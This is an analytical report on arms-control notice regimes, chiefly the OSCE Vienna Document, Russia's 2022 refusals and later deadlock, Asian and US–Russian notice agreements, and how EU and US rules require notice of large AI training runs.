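The refusals also added little to the warning governments already had. The United States had been tracking the build-up for months and publishing its estimates. On 17 February, Russia's delegation mocked the predictions at the OSCE's *1355th Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2022), listing the dates predicted for an invasion, from April 2021 to 16 February 2022. It also quoted Ukrainian leaders who had played down the danger. Those leaders had an economic motive, since the alarm was costing two to three billion dollars a month, according to the head of the ruling party's parliamentary group.

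Russia's refusal could not settle the argument over whether it would invade, because it had also refused in April 2021 and had not invaded. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government put the chance of an invasion at 60%. It thought Russia was 95% likely to refuse to explain itself if it meant to invade, and 80% likely if it only meant to frighten Ukraine. A refusal would raise the government's estimate only to 64%, while a full answer and access for inspectors would lower it to 27%. The procedure could have provided strong evidence only if Russia had cooperated, which a government preparing an attack was unlikely to do.

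Belarus's conduct was even less useful as a guide. It let Russia invade from its territory, although it would have seemed less worrying than Russia to a neighbour judging by manners, because it replied, attended and received visitors. The Belarusian diplomats may not have known what Russia intended, in which case they could not have given a true answer about it. Their refusal to say when the Russians would leave was a better guide to the danger than their willingness to talk.

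The meetings may have been most useful because they let the United States and Ukraine give their troop estimates to all the participating states, including small ones with no satellites of their own. The state that moves its troops is supposed to explain them, but here the information came from states other than Russia and Belarus, and it was useful only if the listeners trusted American intelligence.

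Ukraine pointed out that after the joint meeting of April 2021, Russia had disregarded the recommendations and sent more troops. On 18 February 2022, it therefore asked the other governments to go beyond another list of recommendations and use the week's discussions as the basis for concrete measures in Brussels and other capitals. In its statement that day, the EU threatened "massive consequences", but these would come only after further aggression had taken place.

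Lehti argues that governments found it easier to wait for the invasion than to act before it, and calls their efforts "too little, too late". He thinks they should have imposed economic sanctions during the build-up. Whether this would have deterred Russia is uncertain, and sanctions imposed in advance can no longer serve as a threat. But governments could have decided on sanctions without Russia's answers, because they had the troop estimates and Chapter III did not oblige them to wait for the procedure to finish.

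## What is left of the Vienna Document since 2022, and why has it not been revised?

The 2011 text of the Vienna Document is still in force. Russia stopped applying most of it in 2022. Most of the other 56 participating states still apply at least parts of it, but several now withhold some information from Russia. States tried and failed to reissue the text in 2016 and 2021, so the deadlock began before the full-scale war.

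### What states proposed to change

*The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019), a paper for the PIR Center in Moscow, describes the proposals that states made before the 2016 meeting. France proposed lower thresholds for notice, and every other EU member co-sponsored the proposal. Poland and Ukraine were among the states that wanted a stronger risk-reduction mechanism. Germany suggested independent fact-finding missions, and the United States and Russia raised the possibility of additional inspections.

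In October 2019 Germany presented a single package that drew on many of these ideas. It had 32 sponsors when it was presented, according to the OSCE's *928th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2019). The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) counts 34, namely all NATO members at the time plus Sweden, Finland, Georgia and Ukraine. The costs in the table follow from how each measure would work.

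| Proposal | Gap it would close | Cost to a state that accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower thresholds for notice and observation | Exercises just below 9,000 or 13,000 troops | More notices to send and more observers to host |
| More information about large snap exercises | Neighbours hear of them only when troops move, and may never see them | Foreign officers learn how fast its units really deploy |
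| More inspections and evaluation visits, with larger teams | Three inspections can use up a state's quota by spring | More visits at times it does not choose |
| Extra inspections and impartial fact-finding in a crisis | A state can answer a Chapter III request without explaining anything | It can no longer keep a deployment ambiguous, even a defensive one |

In 2017 the OSCE gave a military reason for lower thresholds, which was that smaller forces now have more powerful capabilities. But states can still disagree about which troops count towards a lower threshold. In 2021 Russia told the Forum for Security Co-operation that Zapad-2021, which it had advertised with about 200,000 participants, would involve no more than 6,400 troops under a single operational command. The American delegation asked how Russia had arrived at 6,400 and was told to read the Vienna Document. By Russia's count,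 the exercise would have fallen below even a threshold of 7,000.

Russia argues that snap exercises must surprise the troops. That argument is weaker against the 2019 package than against advance notice, because the United States described the package as offering "real-time insights" into such exercises, and observers who arrive on the second day do not spoil the surprise.

One argument for allowing extra inspections in a crisis draws on the Russian build-up near Ukraine in spring 2021. The United States argued that the package would have let states inspect the build-up without using up Russia's quota. A willing host can already accept more visits than the rules require. According to Shakirov, by the end of October 2014, 27 states had taken part in 19 inspections and other verification visits in Ukraine, and 11 states had taken part in five in Russia. The package would have mattered most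 for a host that admits inspectors only when the rules require it.

Before 2022, Russia kept to the letter of the Vienna Document on snap exercises and on exercises just under 13,000 troops, according to the Security and Human Rights Monitor. Tighter wording can restrain a government that follows the letter of the text. But in January 2022 Russia refused inspections even though its quota was not used up, so a larger quota would have made no difference.

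### Why the text stayed as it was

Revision needs the consent of all 57 states. In the 2000s it was mainly Western governments that had other priorities. After Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007, some of them refused to discuss Russian proposals for the Vienna Document. Russia then started the process that led to the 2011 edition. It also initiated two of the four decisions that states added in 2012 and 2013, including the one on notice of smaller exercises.

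After 2014 the two sides reversed positions, with Western states seeking a thorough revision because relations were bad and Russia refusing one for the same reason. At the special meetings of 9 November 2016 and 20 October 2021, Russia also blocked a reissue of the existing text. The OSCE's *Special Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2021) records that the reissue would only have merged the four later decisions, all already in force, into one document. Britain called this housekeeping, and Canada compared it to version control that would let inspectors and their hosts work from the same text.

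Russia replied that a new edition would send a false signal that all was well. It said it could envisage a revision only if NATO abandoned its policy of "containment", respected Russian interests and restored normal relations, including military ones. It also named sanctions and NATO's pursuit of military superiority as obstacles. TASS's *Russia rejects proposals to modernize Vienna Document* reports that Andrei Belousov, a Russian diplomat, took the same position at the United Nations.

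To support its position, Russia's delegation argued that states had developed these measures fastest in periods of co-operation. The Stockholm talks only partly support this, because western governments already had a detailed proposal ready when Soviet policy changed. An American delegate similarly said in 2019 that states had to be ready when an opportunity came.

NATO states kept asking for new rules, so the deadlock cannot be explained by saying that they saw no use in them for a government that evaded the old ones. In December 2020, 45 states issued a joint statement supporting the document, and the UK Government's *OSCE Ministerial Council* gives the statement's aim as substantial progress on an update within a year. The United States did reject voluntary measures, arguing that some states would not carry them out. It also opposed designing a new arms control system while the existing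 one needed repair.

Russia's complaint that the package left out its interests had some merit. Shakirov suggested that Russia ask for information on troops who rotate through other countries, for naval measures, and for visits to American missile defence bases in Europe. None of these is among the measures in the United States' description of the package, although the larger inspection teams were originally a Russian idea. The package would therefore have been most demanding for a state that relied on large land exercises and frequent alerts. But its sponsors said it was open to negotiation, and France complained in 2021 that Russia had refused any dialogue on it. If Russia wanted naval measures, it could have made its agreement conditional on them.

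### Who still applies the rules

Russia gave up its obligations in stages. It stopped admitting inspectors in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and the German Federal Foreign Office dates its permanent retreat to March 2022. Russia last supplied its yearly data on forces in December 2021. In early 2023 Konstantin Gavrilov, its chief delegate on military security in Vienna, confirmed in writing that it would supply none for that year.

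Gavrilov blamed other states, according to *Russia Reneges on Military Data Sharing Commitment* (Rosa Hernández, 2023). He said that the Czech Republic had suspended its commitments towards Russia and that Ukraine would not take part in the 2023 exchange, so Russia would be giving data to two governments that gave none in return. He also accused 29 states of failing to send some notices on time and the Netherlands of removing Russia from its list of recipients. The United States replied that it was still sending everything to everyone, including Russia.

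Some of these complaints are probably accurate, since several governments have openly restricted what they share. *Russia’s military transparency and NATO countries’ provocative military activities* (Bushuev, 2025), a statement by the deputy head of the Russian delegation, reports that Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands say they will not invite Russia to the visits and military contacts that Chapter IV provides for. Czechia, Poland and Ukraine mark some of their documents as not for all participating states. But Russia had closed its territory to inspectors and invaded a participating state before it cited these restrictions as its reason for withholding data, which weakens its claim to be merely responding.

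Secrecy also has military advantages for Russia. In August 2022 Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, said that without trust, verification becomes "a source of intelligence information". Soviet officers had raised much the same objection before Helsinki. Gabriela Iveliz Rosa Hernández, in a chapter of Friesendorf and Kartsonaki's *OSCE Insights 2023* (2024), adds that heavy losses in Ukraine gave Russia more to hide. She thinks NATO members, too, had come to see ambiguity as more useful for deterrence than openness, although officials in Washington still wanted to keep the Vienna Document in late 2023.

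Withholding notices from Russia has drawbacks for Western governments. Gavrilov complained that Russia had learned from the press about Orion-23, a large exercise in France. Once such gaps are routine, Russia can no longer treat a missing notice as a warning. In *How Russia’s retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (2023), Rosa Hernández points out that the restrictions may not even keep the information secret, because Belarus still receives data and could pass it on.

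In February 2023, 50 of the 57 states had supplied their yearly data and four more had said theirs would be late. The compliance report that the U.S. Department of State published in April 2025 covers 2024 and shows how uneven practice had become by then:

- Russia supplied no data and no notices beyond routine quarterly summaries, even to states that had sent Russia their own data.
- Armenia had supplied no data since 2019, citing its conflict with Azerbaijan. Kyrgyzstan last supplied data for 2014 and Uzbekistan for 2003.
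- Belarus caused no new problems, but the findings against it from 2022 remained open. They include its failure to give accurate and timely notice of the Russian troops who were preparing to attack Ukraine from its territory.
- Turkmenistan sent its yearly reports and accepted every inspection that other states requested.

At the end of 2024, Armenia, Poland, Russia and Tajikistan still had an official pause on visits because of Covid-19. Tajikistan accepted an inspection anyway, and Poland voluntarily let other states observe an exercise. No state tried to inspect Russia, Poland or Armenia that year. Poland's pause is awkward for NATO because its members had rightly doubted the same excuse when Russia used it in 2022.

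In December 2025 the German Federal Foreign Office said states were still carrying out a large number of measures elsewhere in the OSCE area, though it gave no figure. Visits under these measures keep inspectors trained and may reassure smaller neighbours, but they do not cover the Russian army, which was the main reason for most of these rules. SWP, a foreign policy institute in Berlin, notes that the OSCE's system was not designed for a war between its participating states.

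### Zapad-2025

Russia and Belarus held Zapad-2025, the first Zapad exercise since 2021, from 12 to 16 September 2025. Neighbouring states remembered that Russian troops had entered Ukraine from Belarus after the exercise there in February 2022. This time Belarus moved its part of the exercise away from the borders of NATO states and invited every OSCE state to observe, whereas in 2022 it had invited officers only from Latvia and Lithuania.

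Bushuev told the OSCE that officials from 23 countries, including Hungary, Türkiye and the United States, observed the Belarusian stage, along with a representative of the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre. Most NATO and EU members stayed away. The American delegation had given a reason to distrust such invitations four years earlier, when it warned that visitors' days can promote military contacts but can also "advance false and confusing narratives". But the governments that stayed away gave up a chance to see the exercise for themselves, and Russia could accuse them of demanding openness and then declining to observe.

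The American presence probably had as much to do with Washington's relations with Minsk as with the Vienna Document. *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* (Liang, 2025) reports that an American envoy had met President Lukashenko about a week earlier and announced that Belarus would free 52 political prisoners in return for relief from some sanctions on its airline. The Belarusian defence ministry then published a video of two American officers shaking hands with their hosts.

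The published figures for the exercise again covered different things:

| Figure | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Vladimir Putin | The whole exercise |
| 30,000 | A Lithuanian deputy defence minister, in August | Russian and Belarusian troops expected to take part |
| 8,000 | A Lithuanian intelligence official | Troops in Belarus, of whom 2,000 were Russian |

By the Lithuanian figure, the Belarusian stage was below the threshold for notice, so Belarus was inviting observers voluntarily. The most reassuring number was that of Russian troops, 2,000 compared with nearly 30,000 in Belarus before the 2022 invasion. Believing it did not require trusting Minsk, because it came from a Lithuanian official, whose government had good reason to fear the exercise.

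The doubts concern Russia's part. If both Lithuanian figures are right, about 22,000 troops were exercising outside Belarus. At least some were in the zone of application, because Putin visited a range in Nizhny Novgorod province, well west of the Urals. If enough of these troops were in the field in Europe under one command, Russia had to notify the other states and perhaps invite them to observe. The Kremlin said that 16 countries sent observers to Zapad-2025 and six others sent troops, but inviting only some states would not have met that duty.

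EU officials called on both countries to comply fully with the Vienna Document. Bushuev replied that Western restrictions had obliged Russia to take countermeasures, including over the Vienna Document, and that it would be naive to expect anything else. He did not claim that Russia had given notice or that its forces were too small to require it. Russia had cited troop numbers and definitions to defend its exercises in 2014 and 2017, but by 2025 it no longer claimed that the rules permitted what it was doing.

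Observers in Belarus could help show that no invasion force was assembling there. But the Vienna Document gave them no right to learn about the part of the exercise in which Belarusian and Russian forces practised planning the use of tactical nuclear weapons and the deployment of Oreshnik, a new Russian intermediate-range missile.

### Did Poland understate Iron Defender 2025?

Poland held its own large exercise, Iron Defender, in the same month. Bushuev said that Cezary Tomczyk, a Polish deputy defence minister, had said in a television interview that it involved around 30,000 troops, but that Poland had reported only around 8,000 at the OSCE. This charge deserves an answer, as it is more specific than the one Russia made against unnamed NATO countries in 2019.

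The larger figure is sound, as Liang also gives more than 30,000 troops for Iron Defender. Bushuev is the only source for the figure of 8,000. It is plausible because the delegates he was addressing could check it against what Poland had sent them, but he had an obvious interest in the comparison.

If both numbers are right, Poland left about 22,000 people, nearly three-quarters of the advertised total, out of its count. As with Russia's low figures for Zapad-2017, it is impossible to tell from the totals whether Poland applied the counting rules properly or used them to avoid observers. A report of 8,000 would be below the threshold for notice, so Poland may have sent it to meet the rule on announcing at least one exercise a year.

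An inspection could have counted the troops, but Poland had not lifted its Covid-19 pause on inspections by the end of 2024. Russia was also in a poor position to demand access that it denied to everyone else. Western governments had treated a similar gap in Russia's figures as a sign of evasion, so they would be more convincing if Poland published its calculation.

Bushuev weakened his case by adding Iron Defender to other exercises in Germany, Finland and the Baltic region, which he said shared "a single underlying operational concept". By his count, they involved 60,000 troops, almost ten times as many as Zapad-2025. That would give Zapad little more than 6,000 troops, although Putin had just claimed 100,000, so Bushuev was evidently comparing all the NATO exercises with the Belarusian stage alone. He was also combining separate exercises into one total, which Russia's ambassador had objected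 to when NATO did it for Zapad-2017.

### The discussions in 2026

Russia later questioned whether notices are useful at all. On 13 May 2026 its chief delegate told the Forum that Western representatives were hypocritical to present information about NATO exercises as a way to reduce tension. Zhdanova (2026), in *О провокационной военной деятельности стран Запада* ("On the provocative military activity of Western countries"), asked how details of military preparations against Russia could reduce the danger of war. She cited Sword 26, an American-led series with 15,500 troops in eight countries, and described it and exercises in Finland and Sweden as one cycle.

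Notices let Russia check NATO's troops against a declared plan, but this helps only a government that wants to be reassured. Zhdanova said that Russia would rather discuss reducing provocative exercises, preventing incidents and renewing military contacts. She added that Russia had offered such talks between 2017 and 2021 and that NATO delegations had not responded.

The two sides' stated wishes come closest on contacts and incident prevention. In a paper for the European Leadership Network, Graef (2025) recommends contacts between armed forces to manage the risk of escalation. He also recommends reviewing the requirements for notice and observation, partly because drones and long-range precision weapons now let a state strike deep into a neighbour's territory without first assembling the divisions that the thresholds were written to detect. He recalls that neutral states used informal initiatives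 to overcome deadlocks in the CSCE.

The OSCE's foreign ministers are due to meet in Lugano, Switzerland, in December 2026. They could ask the Forum to start revising the document, but only by consensus. The smallest step they could agree on is the reissue that Russia blocked in 2016 and 2021, which would give no state new duties.

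## How have similar agreements fared in Asia and between nuclear powers?

India and Pakistan, China and India, and the two Koreas have made agreements about military exercises near their shared borders. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce long-range missile launches, and in 1989 to announce one large nuclear exercise a year. None of these agreements lets the other side observe or inspect an exercise. The United States and Russia have continued to give notice during the war in Ukraine, while the Asian agreements did little to prevent the worst crises that followed them.

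### India and Pakistan after Brasstacks

In the winter of 1986–87 India held Brasstacks, an exercise in the desert near Pakistan. It involved more than 500,000 troops, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii. Pakistan could not rule out an attack, so it moved its own divisions towards the border, and India then sent reinforcements.

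The two governments ended the crisis in February 1987 by agreeing to pull troops back from a sector between the Ravi and Chenab rivers within 15 days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India, Pakistan to Cut Forces on Border*, they also promised to remove mines, close temporary airfields and lower the readiness of their navies. India accepted that some of the Pakistani movements had been "a precautionary measure". By then, the misread exercise had led both countries to mobilise their armies, and the crisis had lasted weeks.

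After another scare over troop manoeuvres in 1990, India and Pakistan signed an agreement on advance notice of exercises on 6 April 1991. Its thresholds are based on type of formation, not number of soldiers. Along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, a state must announce exercises by a division or more. Along the settled international border, it must announce exercises by a corps (two or more divisions) or more within 75 kilometres. The notice period is 30 days for a division, 60 for a corps and 90 for anything larger. The agreement also bars exercises by a division or more within 5 kilometres of the border, and the main force in a large exercise near the border may not point towards the other country.

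No later crisis between India and Pakistan began with a misread exercise. The agreement may deserve some credit for this, although both armies had also learned the danger from Brasstacks. The later crises started with events the agreement does not cover. In 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control at Kargil in small groups, and in December 2001 India openly mobilised its army after an attack on its parliament. In April 2025, before another round of fighting, Pakistan claimed the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India.

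India and Pakistan have sometimes kept much simpler promises, even while fighting. *Military Confidence Building Measures between India and Pakistan* (2025), from the Indian army think tank CLAWS, describes how both sides honoured an informal agreement not to use their air forces during a skirmish in Kutch. The two countries have also exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992, under a 1988 agreement not to attack them.

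A second notice agreement, from 2005, covers ballistic missile tests. Each state must give 72 hours' notice before a five-day period in which it plans to launch. Alberque and colleagues report that each side complains that the other has not announced launches it should have. They also note that a state may fire several missiles in the same period, which could raise fears of a surprise attack combined with a test.

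India and Pakistan's agreement to notify each other of missile tests exempts cruise missiles. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired one that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace before crashing. India could not have given advance notice of an accident, but it also failed to use its hotlines with Pakistan and did not acknowledge the launch until 48 hours later.

### China and India

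China and India fought a war over their border in 1962 and have never agreed where it runs. They call the frontier between their forces the Line of Actual Control. In 1996 they agreed to limit exercises near it, and a protocol of 2005, quoted in Outlook India's *Confidence Building Measures*, added the details:

- Both sides should avoid exercises of more than a division, about 15,000 troops, close to the line. If one takes place anyway, its main force must not face the other side.
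- A state must give 15 days' notice of an exercise of more than a brigade group, about 5,000 troops, close to the line.

Local commanders pass on these notices at border meetings, and the other side may ask for clarification. Alberque and colleagues describe the 15,000 figure as a limit on deployments, but this article of the protocol applies it only to exercises.

In the spring of 2020, large numbers of Chinese troops moved up to the Line of Actual Control in Ladakh. The Indian press reported that they had come from an exercise further back. On 15 June, a fight in the Galwan Valley killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese.

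If the reports are right, China may not have had to give notice of the exercise, because the duty applies only in "close proximity" to the line. The protocol sets its thresholds in troop numbers but gives no distance in kilometres. The agreement between India and Pakistan is clearer because it specifies a 75-kilometre belt, which includes some of the ground where an army would assemble. Even a precise distance would not have settled the matter in Ladakh, because the two governments would have measured it from different lines.

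Notice of the exercise would also have given little warning of what happened next. Troops who leave a training ground and drive to a disputed valley are no longer exercising, and whoever sent them wanted to change the situation on the ground, not reassure the other side. The channels for talks held up better than the limits. Corps commanders began meeting in June 2020 without any formal agreement to do so, and held their 23rd round of talks in October 2025.

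China has been more willing to give notice where it has few disputes. In 1996 it signed an agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan that provides for notice of exercises and deployments in the border regions. Alberque and colleagues compare it to the Vienna Document. The five states agreed on force reductions the next year and founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in 2001. With the United States, China has accepted only a non-binding 2014 text on notice of major military activities, which does not oblige either side to announce any particular activity.

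### The two Koreas

In September 2018 North and South Korea agreed to ban some military exercises rather than give notice of them. Neither army could fire artillery or hold field manoeuvres of regiment size or larger within 5 kilometres of the demarcation line that has divided them since the Korean War. The agreement also created no-fly zones along the line and banned live-fire drills in parts of the sea.

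A ban is easier to check than a threshold, because a single shell fired in the zone breaks it and nobody has to count troops or ask who commands them. But it gives the two sides fewer occasions to cooperate once relations worsen. The large exercises by South Korea and the United States that worried North Korea mostly took place further south, so they could continue.

The no-fly zones hampered surveillance by keeping South Korean reconnaissance aircraft away from the line. After North Korea launched a spy satellite in November 2023, South Korea suspended them so that its aircraft could watch the North's artillery again. The North renounced the whole agreement the next day. South Korea suspended the rest in June 2024, after the North sent balloons filled with rubbish across the border.

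In August 2025 South Korea's new president, Lee Jae-myung, promised to restore the agreement step by step, though the North had said a few weeks earlier that it had no interest in any proposal from Seoul. Restoring the mutual ban on drills near the line would need the North to take part, although South Korea can stop its own drills there unilaterally.

### The American and Russian notices

The Soviet Union and the United States agreed in 1971 that each would announce missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other. Their agreement of 31 May 1988 covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The US Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) gives its purpose as reducing the risk of nuclear war caused by misinterpretation, miscalculation or accident.

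The launching state gives the date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead, and the notice stays valid for four days. For a submarine launch, the state gives only a general area of sea as the launch area, which protects the vessel's position. The two governments exchange these notices through permanently equipped offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow.

The 1989 *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, as published by the US Department of Defense, requires each state to notify the other of only one major strategic exercise with heavy bombers each calendar year, at least 14 days ahead. Each state may choose which exercise. Russia could therefore hold its nuclear exercise of May 2026 without public warning and still comply, either by telling Washington privately or by giving notice of a different exercise that year.

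Both agreements appear to be still in operation, though the evidence is better for launches. The State Department said in April 2025 that both remained in force independently of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals. Alberque and colleagues infer that compliance continued after New START expired on 5 February 2026, because neither side had accused the other. Silence is weak evidence when the notices are confidential, but there have been two more specific claims since:

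- On 12 May Russia tested its Sarmat missile, the first known successful flight since April 2022, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). The Kremlin said it had notified the United States, as TAG24's *Russia tests long-range missile as expiration of US nuclear treaty lifts restrictions* reported.
- On 28 August Russia fired another intercontinental missile, from Plesetsk to Kamchatka. Infobae's *Rusia probó un misil balístico intercontinental de combustible sólido* (2026) says that Washington had more than 24 hours' notice, without giving a source.

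Russia also notified the United States in November 2024 before it fired an Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile, so the 1988 agreement probably did not require this. Russia did not claim in the notice that the launch was a test. The notice was useful to Washington because it distinguished the launch from an attack on the United States, and Moscow had every reason to want Washington to believe it.

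### Why the launch notices lasted

Fearon's argument that exercise notices are uninformative, because an attacker could send them too, does not apply to launch notices. The other side's radars and satellites can check a launch notice within minutes. If Russia announces one missile bound for Kamchatka, American sensors should see one missile on that course. Unlike notice of an exercise, a launch notice gives an attacker no cover, because a nuclear first strike would need a great many missiles on other courses.

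A mistake about a launch would also endanger both the United States and Russia almost at once. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Neither country gains from uncertainty about launches, but Russia has often seemed to gain from its neighbours' uncertainty about its exercises.

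Launch notices also require little extra effort. A state that fires a missile over the ocean has to warn ships and aircraft to keep clear anyway, and it doesn't have to admit foreign officers. China has still avoided a launch agreement with the United States. Alberque and colleagues think it may fear that American intelligence would learn from the notices when to watch. However, China did tell the United States and several other countries before it fired a missile far into the Pacific in September 2024.

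Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow agreements between two states last, while broader and more intrusive ones tend to fail. The American and Russian record supports this. In 2000 the two countries agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data, but it never opened because of disputes over missile defence, funding and legal liability. In 2008 Russia stopped sending launch notices under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code with about 150 member states, complaining that the United States was not complying. But there was no reported interruption to notices under the two countries' 1988 agreement.

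The lesson has limits. Russia lost little by stopping the Hague notices while Washington still received much the same information through the other channel. The notice agreement between India and Pakistan is also narrow and bilateral, but its record is patchy. An agreement that lets each side pick one exercise a year is hard to break, so its survival is a small achievement.

Western governments now want to extend launch notices to more states. In May 2026 Britain, France and the United States called for a multilateral mechanism, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*. In August the United States and 40 other countries urged states to give at least a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches. The Russian foreign ministry rejected the appeal as unfounded, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT. But the ministry did not consider Russia one of the states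 addressed, the Russian magazine Profile reported, presumably because it believes Russia already gives such notice.

### What is peculiar to Europe

| | India and Pakistan | China and India | The two Koreas | United States and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A division or a corps, depending on the border | About 5,000 troops | Ban on regiment-sized manoeuvres within 5 km | Every long-range ballistic missile launch; one bomber exercise a year |
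| Lead time | 30 to 90 days | 15 days | None needed | 24 hours; 14 days |
| Means of checking | Own intelligence | Own intelligence and questions at border meetings | Own intelligence, limited by no-fly zones | Early-warning radars and satellites |
| Durability | Outlasted the crises of 1999 and 2001–2002 | Did not prevent the 2020 clashes | About five years | Since 1988 and 1990 |
| Interest in being believed | Strong when the exercise is innocent | Weak when one side wants to move the line | Weak once both sides preferred shows of force | Strong on both sides |

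States in both Europe and Asia have agreed on advance notice, thresholds and lead times for exercises, usually after a scare. The European arrangements also give states the right to observe and inspect, and they involve more states. When Russia refused to explain its troop activity in 2022, 44 governments attended the meeting it missed. India can complain only to China if it believes that China has broken their 1996 agreement. Unlike the Vienna Document, the Asian agreements restrict which way an exercise may face or how near the border it may come.

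A 2009 agreement between Russia and China, since extended to December 2030, requires each country to notify the other when it launches a missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres in the other's general direction. After the first five years, each may leave two launches a year unannounced. This preserves some surprise for both armed forces, but a third unannounced launch in a year is a breach. Europe never adopted a similar limit for the Vienna Document's exemption for snap exercises.

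## Who must already give notice of a large AI training run?

Companies that intend to offer a very large AI model in the European Union must tell the European Commission, usually around when training starts. The US government collected similar reports in 2024 but no longer requires them. Both requirements cover reports from companies to regulators. The United States and Russia notify each other before a missile launch, but no known agreement obliges a state to tell a rival before a large training run begins, although researchers have proposed one.

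### What a training run is, and what a notice could contain

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The model behind a chatbot contains billions of numbers, called parameters. Thousands of chips process text in small pieces, called tokens, and adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. This main stage, called pre-training, often lasts weeks or months. Companies then train the model further, for example by rewarding it when it solves a problem correctly.

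Regulators measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For most language models, six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens gives a fair estimate. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. With 20,000 chips that each have a theoretical peak of 10^15 operations a second and achieve 40% of that in practice, the run takes about 17 days.

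Governments care more about what a model can do than about how much computation was used to train it, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A company can estimate the computation before training starts because it has to reserve its chips in advance. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, since a huge run may produce a harmless weather model, and better methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation. Troop numbers are a similarly rough guide to what an army can do.

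A notice modelled on the Vienna Document could give the start date, size, place and purpose of a run. For example, a company in Northland might give notice that it plans to train a general-purpose model from 1 March to the end of May, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips at a named data centre. The notice could also list planned safety tests, such as whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon. Exercise notices have no equivalent of this list, which would be useful because a model can endanger its owner as well as its owner's rivals.

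### The European Union's notice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and presents "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. *Article 52* of the Act, as amended up to July 2026, requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

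In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects a company to estimate the total computation before pre-training. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company has to notify, so a notice can fall due before training starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep checking as training goes on.

The rule sets no minimum lead time. A company that completed its estimate on 1 March and began training the next day might be able to wait until 15 March to notify the Commission and still meet the two-week limit. This is closer to the notice a state gives of a snap exercise than to the 42 days for a planned one. A company that knew the size of its run months ahead would have to notify much earlier. The guidelines are not legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide when a company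 "knew".

The EU is stricter than the Vienna Document about what counts as one activity. It counts computation cumulatively and treats any later training by the same company as part of the same model. A company therefore cannot avoid giving notice by splitting 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP into two equal stages, whereas two armies can avoid it by exercising under separate commanders. But this approach also seems to require only one notice per model. If a company later does another very large run to improve a model it has already reported, Article 52 does not clearly require a second notice.

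The notice can be short. Under the guidelines, it should give the amount of computation, to two significant figures, and explain how the company estimated it. It need not include the start date, the place or the planned safety tests. A company may also argue that its model does not present systemic risk, and should then provide evidence such as forecast test scores and details of the model's design. It cannot rely on its own safeguards to avoid being classified as having a systemic-risk model, and the duties for such models apply while the Commission considers its arguments.

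The EU's notice requirement covers companies outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This includes offering it through an app or a cloud service. An American or Chinese company may therefore have to notify the Commission about a run in its own country. The requirement does not cover a government laboratory that trains a model for its own use and places nothing on the EU market, or a company whose model can only play chess or forecast the weather.

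Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations of models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither group concerned late or missing notices of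 training runs.

### The American rule that lapsed

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing powerful AI models that could threaten national security. These companies had to report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training (Federal Register, 2024), explain how they protected the training process and the finished model from theft, and give the results of safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

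The department carried out a compulsory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule for runs of more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the following six months. A company that had filed a report would have to keep filing until it no longer met the requirements and had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed.

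This would have given the government much earlier notice than the EU's rule, at least for runs that companies planned well ahead. A report for January to March would have included a run planned for August. But a company that decided on a run in April and started it in May could have waited until after the quarter ended to report it. The Vienna Document avoids this problem by requiring both a yearly calendar and a separate notice of each exercise.

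The rule would also have covered computing clusters. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). A cluster at that threshold, working at 40% of its theoretical speed, could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 29 days. The government would therefore have known where companies could do such runs even before they planned any.

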